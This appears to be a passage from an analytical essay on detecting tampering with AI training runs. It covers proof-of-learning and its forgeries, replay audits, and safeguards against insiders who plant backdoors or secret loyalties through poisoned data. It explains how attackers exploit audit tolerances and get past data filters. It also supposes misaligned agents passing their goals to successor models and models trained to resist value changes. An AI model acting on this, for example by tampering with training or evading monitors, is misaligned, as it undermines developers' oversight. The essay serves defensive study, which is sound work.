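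The formula also requires the auditor to pick each step separately. In practice she has to start from a saved checkpoint, so repeating every step up to the next checkpoint takes less computation than repeating scattered steps. If the developer of the 100,000-step run saved a checkpoint every 100 steps, the auditor might repeat 10 of the 1,000 stretches between checkpoints. That is still 1,000 steps, but if the 100 altered steps are all in one stretch, her chance of catching any of them falls from 63% to 1%.

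Volunteers who share the work, as Donaghy and colleagues propose for Open-1B, would need some coordination. If they all picked steps at random, 80,957 checks would still leave about 37% of the steps unchecked, because many volunteers would pick the same ones.

The developer must not know in advance which steps the auditor will repeat, so the auditor should choose them only after the developer has committed to its record, for example by publishing a hash that covers every checkpoint and batch of data. Otherwise a dishonest developer could prepare correct records for the chosen steps and invent the rest.

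How high the chance of discovery must be depends on whom it is meant to deter. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, considers a developer that would break a rule only if it could still appear to comply. He proposes that governments inspect a random sample of AI chips, which would occasionally save a copy of the weights they were training. The developer would then have to produce a training record that led to those weights. A 63% chance of being caught might well deter such a developer. If a developer simply weighed gains against losses, a 1% chance would deter it only if the penalty were about 99 times what it stood to gain.

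### Proof-of-learning and its forgeries

Sampling works only if the auditor can recognise an altered step after repeating it. With ordinary training software, even an honest step usually gives her slightly different weights. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, proposed a method that accepts small differences:

1. During training, the developer saves the weights at regular intervals and records the settings, which data it used at each step, and hashes of that data.
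2. The auditor checks that the first weights look random in the way the developer claims, or that they came from an earlier model with its own proof.
3. She loads one of the saved checkpoints and repeats the training up to the next.
4. She measures the distance between her weights and the recorded ones, and accepts the record if it is within a tolerance she set beforehand.

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) gives the rule as *d*(θᵢ₊₁, *g*(θᵢ, *x*ᵢ)) ≤ ε, where *g* repeats the training from the recorded weights θᵢ on the data *x*ᵢ, *d* is the distance between the result and the next recorded weights θᵢ₊₁, and ε is the tolerance. To save work, Jia and colleagues had the auditor repeat only the steps with the largest changes in each pass through the data, because they expected a forger to need some unusually large changes.

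Jia and colleagues tested the method on two image-recognition models, measuring error as a percentage of the distance between two independently trained models. When they repeated single steps, the error was about 0.1%. When they repeated the smaller model's whole run from the same starting weights, with the data in the same order, the error was about 95%. They concluded that nobody could reproduce a whole run, so the auditor had to check short stretches. That conclusion was fair for the software they used, though not for Open-1B's.

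Proof-of-learning was mainly meant to settle who had trained a model, or to check work done by hired computers. A thief who had stolen the finished weights would have to forge a training record, and Jia and colleagues argued that this would take at least as much computation as training the model. Another group soon reported forgeries that took less. All seven people who had proposed proof-of-learning then joined Congyu Fang in attacking it. In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) found that the other group's attacks worked only when the auditor used weak settings. Their own attacks worked across different settings and took much less computation than the other group's.

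One weakness was the rule that the auditor check the largest changes, because a forger who knew the rule could control which parts of the record the auditor would repeat. Choosing those parts at random after the developer has committed to its record removes that weakness but leaves the tolerance in place.

### Why a tolerance leaves room for tampering

The tolerance has to be larger than the differences that occur in honest training, or the auditor will accuse honest developers. An attacker can exploit the gap between the two. Suppose honest repetitions of a stretch of training differ by up to 1 unit and the auditor accepts differences of up to 2. An attacker can then move the weights by 1 unit in any direction and still pass.

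An attacker who moves the weights by 1 unit in one stretch of training can do it again in the next, because the auditor starts each check from the recorded checkpoint, which already includes the earlier change. Over 1,000 stretches, he could in principle move the weights by 1,000 units in one direction. Differences of 1 unit that arise without tampering point in random directions and mostly cancel, so they typically add up to only about 32 units. Later training might undo some of the attacker's changes, so 1,000 units is an upper limit.

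A stricter tolerance would leave an attacker less room, but Fang and colleagues explain that nobody understands the effect of these small differences on training precisely enough to choose the best tolerance. The distance between two sets of weights is also a poor guide to how differently the models behave. A small change to certain weights might affect behavior more than a large change spread over all of them.

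### Testing whether the model remembers its data

Someone planting a backdoor has no particular need to save computing power, so he can carry out the full training run and add some undeclared data. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) therefore looks for ways to check which data a model was trained on, even if the developer is willing to spend heavily on deceiving the auditor.

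Their main test uses the fact that a language model usually predicts text it has just trained on a little better than similar text it has never seen. This advantage gradually fades. For each stretch between checkpoints, the auditor compares the model's loss on 1% of the declared documents with its loss on documents the developer kept out of training. The advantage should jump at the checkpoint immediately after that stretch. If it doesn't, the developer may have skipped the documents or invented the checkpoint.

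The method also prevents the developer from choosing convenient starting weights or a convenient order for the data. Software hashes every document, combines the hashes with a short random number and uses the result as the seed for both. Changing one character in one document changes the seed, and therefore the starting weights and the order of the whole dataset. This makes it hard for the developer to invent a harmless dataset afterwards that would appear to have produced the finished model.

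These checks use about 1.3% as much computing as the training itself, not counting any stretches the auditor repeats. Choi and colleagues tried them on a version of GPT-2 with 124 million weights and found the same memory effect in public checkpoints of the Pythia models, which have up to a billion. The checks exposed a record that joined two separate training runs and another with invented checkpoints. They could also detect when the developer had skipped as little as 5% of the declared data in a stretch.

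Secretly added data is harder to find, because the auditor can't test a model's memory of documents she doesn't know about. When Choi and colleagues added data to one stretch, the memory test found nothing unusual. The weights had still moved unusually far, and repeating the stretch confirmed that the record was false. But their smallest addition was 5% of a stretch, or about 25 million tokens. An attacker's 250 poisoned documents, at the average length of those in Open-1B, would total about 340,000 tokens, roughly 70 times less. An attacker could also leave out some declared data to make room for the hidden data, so that the weights moved by a normal amount.

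Choi and colleagues acknowledge that their method misses small additions of data, backdoors and small changes to the weights. It also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, where nobody knows all the training data in advance. It would suit a regulator who suspected a company of training on a large undeclared dataset, but it would give little protection against an employee adding a few hundred documents.

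### Exact replay on three types of GPU

An auditor who can reproduce the weights exactly doesn't need to set a tolerance for differences. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) reproduced weights exactly on three types of Nvidia GPU by controlling how the software rounded numbers.

Their software calculated with 64-bit numbers and rounded the results to 32 bits after each layer of the model. Differences between GPUs usually affect only the last digits, so rounding removes most of them. But rounding can enlarge a difference when two values fall on either side of the boundary between rounding up and rounding down. For example, if one GPU gets 2.4499 and another gets 2.4501, rounding to one decimal place gives 2.4 and 2.5, which are much further apart. The developer's software therefore logs which way it rounded values near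 a boundary, and the auditor's software uses the log to round them the same way.

Every pairing of the three GPU types gave identical weights, both for a 23-million-weight image-recognition model trained from scratch and for GPT-2 fine-tuned on Shakespeare. Training took the developer 20% to 40% longer and the auditor 30% to 70% longer.

Storage was a bigger problem. Even after compression, the image model's log was at least 91 megabytes per step, about as much as the model itself. Over the full run of about 78,000 steps, that would be about 7 terabytes. The auditor needed only about 25 of the logged choices in each step, but the developer couldn't tell in advance which ones.

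The log also gives a dishonest developer a little freedom to alter the model. If the developer knows which GPU the auditor will use, it can work out which logged choices the auditor will copy and falsify those entries. Twenty-five such choices in one step allow about 34 million combinations. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the developer would still have to use the declared data and settings, so it could only select among slightly different models and couldn't insert a backdoor of its choice. That seems likely, since each choice affects only the last digit of one number, but they leave a full analysis to later work.

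Gensyn objected in 2025 that differences between GPUs might sometimes affect the digits the method keeps. The method also needs extra precision, which is awkward because developers often train with 16-bit numbers to save time and memory. Gensyn's own library, RepOps, doesn't need such a log.

### Finding the first disagreement

Exact replay removes the tolerance, but the auditor still repeats the whole run in Srivastava and colleagues' method. If her result differs from the developer's, a third party has to decide who is right without repeating all the training. Verde, which Gensyn published in 2025, reduces the third party's work to one small calculation.

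A customer gives the same training job to two companies, and each returns a hash of its result. If the hashes match, the customer accepts the model. If they don't, a referee, who may be the customer, looks for the first point at which the two runs differ. For a run of 8,000 steps, this might work as follows:

1. Each company sends the referee 20 hashes, one for every 400 steps. The referee finds the first pair that don't match.
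2. Both companies repeat those 400 steps and send a hash for every 20. The referee again finds the first mismatch.
3. They repeat those 20 steps and send a hash for each one, which identifies the first step they disagree about.
4. They break that step into its separate operations, such as multiplying two tables of numbers, and send hashes of what went into and came out of each one.
5. The referee finds the first operation on which they differ. If one company used the wrong operation, the referee can see this from the customer's description of the model. If they used different inputs, each has to prove that its input came from the last point on which they agreed. If only the outputs differ, the referee does that one operation and sees who is right.

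The companies repeat only about 5% of the run during the dispute, and the referee needs about a hundredth of the computing power needed to run the model. Neither company can change its account of the run partway through the dispute, because both had to commit to their hashes before the referee asked for details.

The first disagreement could be a single altered step among 8,000, which a small random sample would probably miss. Verde finds it because a second company has repeated the entire run. The customer therefore pays for at least two full training runs, each slower than usual. On an A100 GPU, training a model with a billion weights took 67% longer with RepOps than with ordinary software. On the smaller T4, it took almost five times as long. Gensyn notes that this is still far less computation than a cryptographic proof would take. Such a proof would need no second company, but it would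 require at least 10,000 times as much computation as the original run.

The check works only if at least one of the companies is honest. If both make the same false change, their hashes match and no dispute begins. If they make different false changes, the referee exposes one and accepts the other's wrong result. The companies therefore need to be as independent as the people who rebuild software. Gensyn warns that two companies using the same data centre might share a fault.

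In 2025 Verde worked only when each company trained on a single GPU, with 32-bit numbers. Open-1B's software had neither limit, and an auditor can check one of the model's training steps without a second company having to repeat the run. Open-1B's designers chose exact hashes partly because proof-of-learning and Choi and colleagues' tests could miss a backdoor that needed only a few documents. Those older methods still have the advantage of working with ordinary training software, because they don't require every calculation to give the same result on every machine.

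## Proposals for protecting training at frontier AI developers

Even the easiest check on a training run requires access to the data and code, which frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, keep secret. Banerjee and Aarne, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, propose safeguards that these companies could put in place themselves. They admit that many would slow researchers down and that some need further study.

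### What each safeguard would record or prevent

Once a team has chosen its training data, it could move the files to write-once storage, where they cannot be changed. Software would periodically recompute the hashes to confirm that the files were still the same. Banerjee and Aarne also propose logging every filter and edit applied to the data, the address and date of each web page, and the name of the model that wrote any synthetic text. Recording the model's name would help with hidden traits like the preference for cats, because these pass most easily between copies of the same model.

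Requiring developers to freeze each version of the data mix and get several signatures for it would be hardest on the people who keep adjusting the mix. The Olmo 3 team tried many mixes before choosing one, and doing this for each would have slowed them badly. A developer could reasonably exempt small experiments and freeze only the data for runs that might lead to a released model.

Freezing the dataset also preserves any poisoned data already in it. In an earlier post, Banerjee suggests running the whole frozen dataset through the finished model and watching for misbehaviour. If a poisoned document contained the trigger phrase, the model would misbehave when processing it, revealing both the backdoor and its trigger.

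A model needs roughly a third as much computing to read a text as to train on it. For the larger Olmo 3 model, that would cost up to about $900,000, and generating replies to check would add to the cost. The test could also miss an inductive backdoor, whose trigger need not appear in the data. Banerjee describes a model that researchers trained to act like the good Terminator from the second film. When they told it that the year was 1984, the year of the first film, it adopted the evil Terminator's goals.

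Developers use filters to remove harmful documents from training data, and Banerjee and Aarne propose keeping the details of these filters from most staff. Nobody has tested whether 250 poisoned documents are enough to plant a backdoor in a model with 5 trillion weights, but suppose they are, and that the filter catches 99.9% of poisoned documents. An attacker who knows nothing about the filter would have to plant about 250,000 documents for 250 to get through, which is still only about 0.0003% of the training text. An insider who has read the filter's code might be able to write 250 documents that all pass.

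Banerjee and Aarne would therefore have separate teams write different filters, require several people to approve changes, and plant known harmful samples to check that the filters still catch them. The samples would reveal a filter that somebody had weakened or switched off, but not a document tailored to get past a working one. They accept that splitting up the work could produce worse filters and would give a lot of power to the few people who understood the whole system.

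A full record of training would include the weights before and after every step, the gradients, the optimizer state, the settings and the batch of data. Storing all of this would be a serious problem. One copy of the larger Olmo 3 model's weights takes about 64 gigabytes, so saving the weights alone at each of its more than 600,000 steps would take about 38,000 terabytes. Saving them every 1,000 steps, as the Allen Institute did for its first OLMo, would take about 38 terabytes.

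Repeating the training between two saved checkpoints could reveal tampering. However, making Open-1B's training exactly repeatable slowed it several-fold, and Banerjee and Aarne call for more research on repeatable runs. Saved checkpoints can also reveal cruder tampering without repeating the training, such as adding random noise to the weights, which makes the loss jump. But Banerjee wouldn't be surprised if developers were moving too fast to check for such jumps.

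An insider might also train a poisoned model separately and swap it for the real one. To prevent this, Banerjee and Aarne propose regularly comparing the hash of the deployed weights with the hash of the approved checkpoint. More than one person would have to approve each deployment, and a log would record who they were, which tests they relied on and how the model should behave. This safeguard probably takes the least work, since hashing even a large model takes minutes and companies deploy new models much less often than they change data.

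Banerjee and Aarne also propose keeping copies of the data in several places. If an outside auditor held one copy, along with the weights, even someone who controlled all the company's storage couldn't rewrite the evidence. But this would give thieves another place to steal the model from, so many developers would refuse. The auditor could instead hold only the hashes, which would be useless to a thief but would still show if something had changed.

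### Three kinds of insider

A lone engineer needs a colleague's approval to change data or code. A small group might include both the person who makes a change and the people who approve it. Executives can replace the approvers or order them to sign off.

| Safeguard | One engineer | Group that can change and approve | Executives who control the reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, hashed data | Prevents later changes, but not poison added earlier | Weak: the group can approve a poisoned new version | Weak: they can order a new version |
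| Protected filters | Makes it harder to tailor poison | Weak if a member knows the filters | Weak: they can demand access |
| Checkpoints and partial re-runs | Can expose undeclared data or a swapped checkpoint | The same, if other people do the re-run | Useful only if outsiders choose the steps and see the results |
| Approval by several people | Strong, if the approvers understand the change | None | None |
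| Tamper-resistant logs | Show who made a change | Show who made it and who approved it | Useful only if someone independent can read them |
| Copies or hashes held outside | Expose later changes | Expose later changes | Expose later changes, but not poison in the original copy |

Requiring several people to approve a change protects training better than the table suggests, because an engineer looking for an accomplice risks being reported by the first colleague he asks. A company could increase that risk by picking one approver at random from another department. That person would need to know enough about training to understand the change.

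Executives are harder to guard against because, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, they can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need and influence internal reviews. One of their precedents is Volkswagen, whose cars contained software that recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. A backdoored model could similarly behave well during evaluations.

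In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), Banerjee is most concerned about states and company leaders. He writes that senior executives and technical leads can bypass security and monitoring requirements, so he evidently doesn't expect an ordinary insider-threat programme to stop them. The same leaders usually oversee such programmes.

Banerjee and Aarne want the US National Institute of Standards and Technology to write voluntary security standards with three levels, defined largely by an attacker's money and staff. The lowest level covers disgruntled employees, along with criminal groups of about ten people with up to $1 million. An executive who can override the controls doesn't need a large team or budget, so a company could meet a high level and still be vulnerable to tampering by its own leadership.

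The threat of prosecution may not deter insiders much. US law on economic espionage clearly covers insiders who act for a foreign government. For other insiders, Banerjee and Aarne expect prosecutors to use the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, an anti-hacking law. They know of no case that has tested it against an employee who used authorized access to subvert a model.

### Banerjee's case that defenders have advantages

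Banerjee nevertheless argues that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment, in which an AI system develops goals that its developers didn't intend. He notes that this doesn't make secret loyalties easy to stop.

Banerjee thinks few people could plausibly be the beneficiary of a model's secret loyalty. He counts about 25 high-priority names, mostly senior officials and heads of AI companies, or 500 to 2,000 if he includes every technical insider with access to the training systems. Auditors could test a model for loyalty to each of them. If they found a secret loyalty and traced it to the attacker, the company could remove that person and retrain the model. It could be more confident in the result than if the misalignment had been accidental, since accidental misalignment might recur in the next run.

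This test works well when the attacker is an engineer. If the model has been made loyal to the chief executive, someone has to be willing to run the test and able to act on the result.

Banerjee also expects attackers to have AI agents do the technical work, because he thinks planting a sophisticated loyalty will be too hard for one researcher without a lot of AI help. The attacker would have to explain the task in fairly plain language, so the company could search its chat logs for such requests. The ByteDance case supports this a little, since Tian says he had GPT write the program that disrupted a colleague's jobs. But a company can search only the services it monitors, and an executive might be able to turn off the monitoring.

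Loyalties in different companies' models are also unlikely to match, so a government could give the same task to models from three developers and investigate any differences between their answers. But Banerjee thinks one company will probably pull far ahead, which would leave no comparable model to check its model against. He suggests more tentatively that defenders who knew how an attacker had planted a loyalty could repeat the method on a test model and learn what traces it leaves.

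Later training could also undo the attacker's work. If he plants a loyalty in the model in month nine of a year-long project, the last three months of ordinary training may remove it unless he has also trained the model to resist changes to its values. He could wait until the end of the project, but companies keep updating their models after release, and those updates might remove it too.

### Who could act as the independent rebuilder

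Debian's rebuilders can download everything they need, but anyone rebuilding a frontier developer's model would have to work inside the company or under contract to it. They would also be unlikely to get the money to repeat a whole training run. Repeating a random sample of training steps would cost less but could easily miss a single altered step.

Repeating as much of post-training as possible might be better. Its datasets are much smaller, and Banerjee and Aarne think that attackers usually need inside access to poison them and that developers may check them less carefully than web data. However, reinforcement learning is the hardest stage to repeat exactly.

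A separate internal team could start checking training soonest. SolarWinds lets very few employees reach the machines that repeat its builds, and an AI developer could likewise give the checking team its own computers and administrators. The training team would file its hashes before the checking team chose which steps to repeat. This could catch tampering by one engineer and probably by a small group. It would be much less reliable against executives who could replace the checking team's manager, and the public would have to trust the company's statement that the results had matched.

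In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to give outside evaluators employee-level access, and OpenAI made the same pledge. Anthropic has since given this access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto their findings on risks, incidents and practices, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR may publicly question.

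METR's brief seems broad enough to include how well Anthropic protects its training. However, Anthropic has withheld the model's architecture, which anyone would need to recompute a training step independently. METR could watch Anthropic's staff repeat some steps, but it would have to trust the code they ran.

Anthropic also chose the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays Accenture directly, and the two already run a joint business group. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. That rule seems sensible, because an evaluator might have to accuse the client's executives.

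OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the company as offering them checkpoints, source code and training data where an evaluation needs them. These are most of what someone would need to rebuild a model. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but complains that they get less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged.

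Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They'll assess whether training rewarded models for covertly working against the developer, whether models do so in tests or have tried it inside the company, and whether OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo will see relevant training data and records of interventions in training, so it might find poison that an engineer had added. But the assessment doesn't require Apollo to confirm that the declared data and code produced the weights. It's also unclear whether a model with a secret loyalty ordered by executives would count as working against its developer.

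Goodfire's assignment relates more closely to the integrity of training, because its main task includes monitoring and debugging training runs by analysing the model's internals. This might reveal a sudden change after somebody swapped a checkpoint, but showing that the weights came from the declared inputs would still require replaying the training.

The evaluators may also depend on employees for the first warning. At ByteDance, a team member found the altered software by chance, according to the former colleagues. Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can at least report the refusal.

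Some employees may be afraid to talk. Weeks before it signed the agreements, OpenAI dismissed three people for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), apparently a copy of a CNBC report, says that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, believe they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes that. Balesni also says former colleagues are now afraid to speak.

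Both companies made their promises voluntarily and could drop them more easily than a legal duty, such as the outside audits Illinois will require from 2028. But an audit of whether a company followed its own safety plan would cover tampering with training only if the plan did. To act as a rebuilder, an auditor would also need computers on which to repeat training steps and the right to choose those steps.

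### What developers disclose

OpenAI's offer to the evaluators shows that it keeps training checkpoints and records of interventions in training. These records could help expose tampering by an insider if the people running the training can't edit them. Anthropic's arrangement with METR shows that Anthropic has risk-assessment staff with wide access to its internal systems, but those staff don't necessarily check for tampering. xAI's promises after the Grok incidents concerned the chatbot's prompts, which are separate from its training.

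Banerjee, writing from outside the companies, isn't confident that leading developers have the monitoring, logging and security his arguments depend on. The Forethought note, also written from outside, expresses similar suspicions. Neither presents this as a finding.

Developers could give outsiders better evidence of how well they protect training without revealing much to competitors. They could publish how many people can alter the training data, whether anyone can approve their own change, and how often a separate team repeats part of a training run. They might reasonably keep details of any weaknesses private until they have fixed them.

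### When AI systems write the code

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models now write most of the code at major AI companies. This weakens the safeguard of having several people approve each change, which works only if they judge it independently. If an engineer has a model write a change and her colleague asks the same model whether it is safe, one compromised model can mislead them both. Similarly, if everyone who rebuilds a program to check it uses the same compiler, one compromised compiler can mislead them all.

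A developer could use another company's model for the review, since that model is unlikely to share a secret loyalty with the developer's own. This would expose the developer's training code to a competitor, unless the developer could run the other company's model on its own computers.

Banerjee and Aarne also count AI agents among the possible attackers. They think a misaligned agent might one day tamper with its successor's training to pass on its own goals, though current models lack the ability. A secretly loyal agent could do the same for the person it serves, by changing the training code or writing synthetic data for the next model. Thompson's infected compiler similarly passed its changes to every new compiler it built. Banerjee expects attackers to wait until AI can tamper with its successors, because one success could then carry over to later models without further work.

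Agents are easier to watch than employees in some respects. A company can record every command an agent runs, read the reasoning it writes before acting, and stop it from communicating privately with other agents. Banerjee warns that this will become harder as models improve, and that a superintelligent model might get around any monitoring.

The company also has to record who asked for what. If an agent works through an engineer's account and only her name appears in the log, investigators can't tell whether she requested a malicious change or the agent made it without her knowledge. They would need her original instructions, the agent's actions and the exact version of the model.
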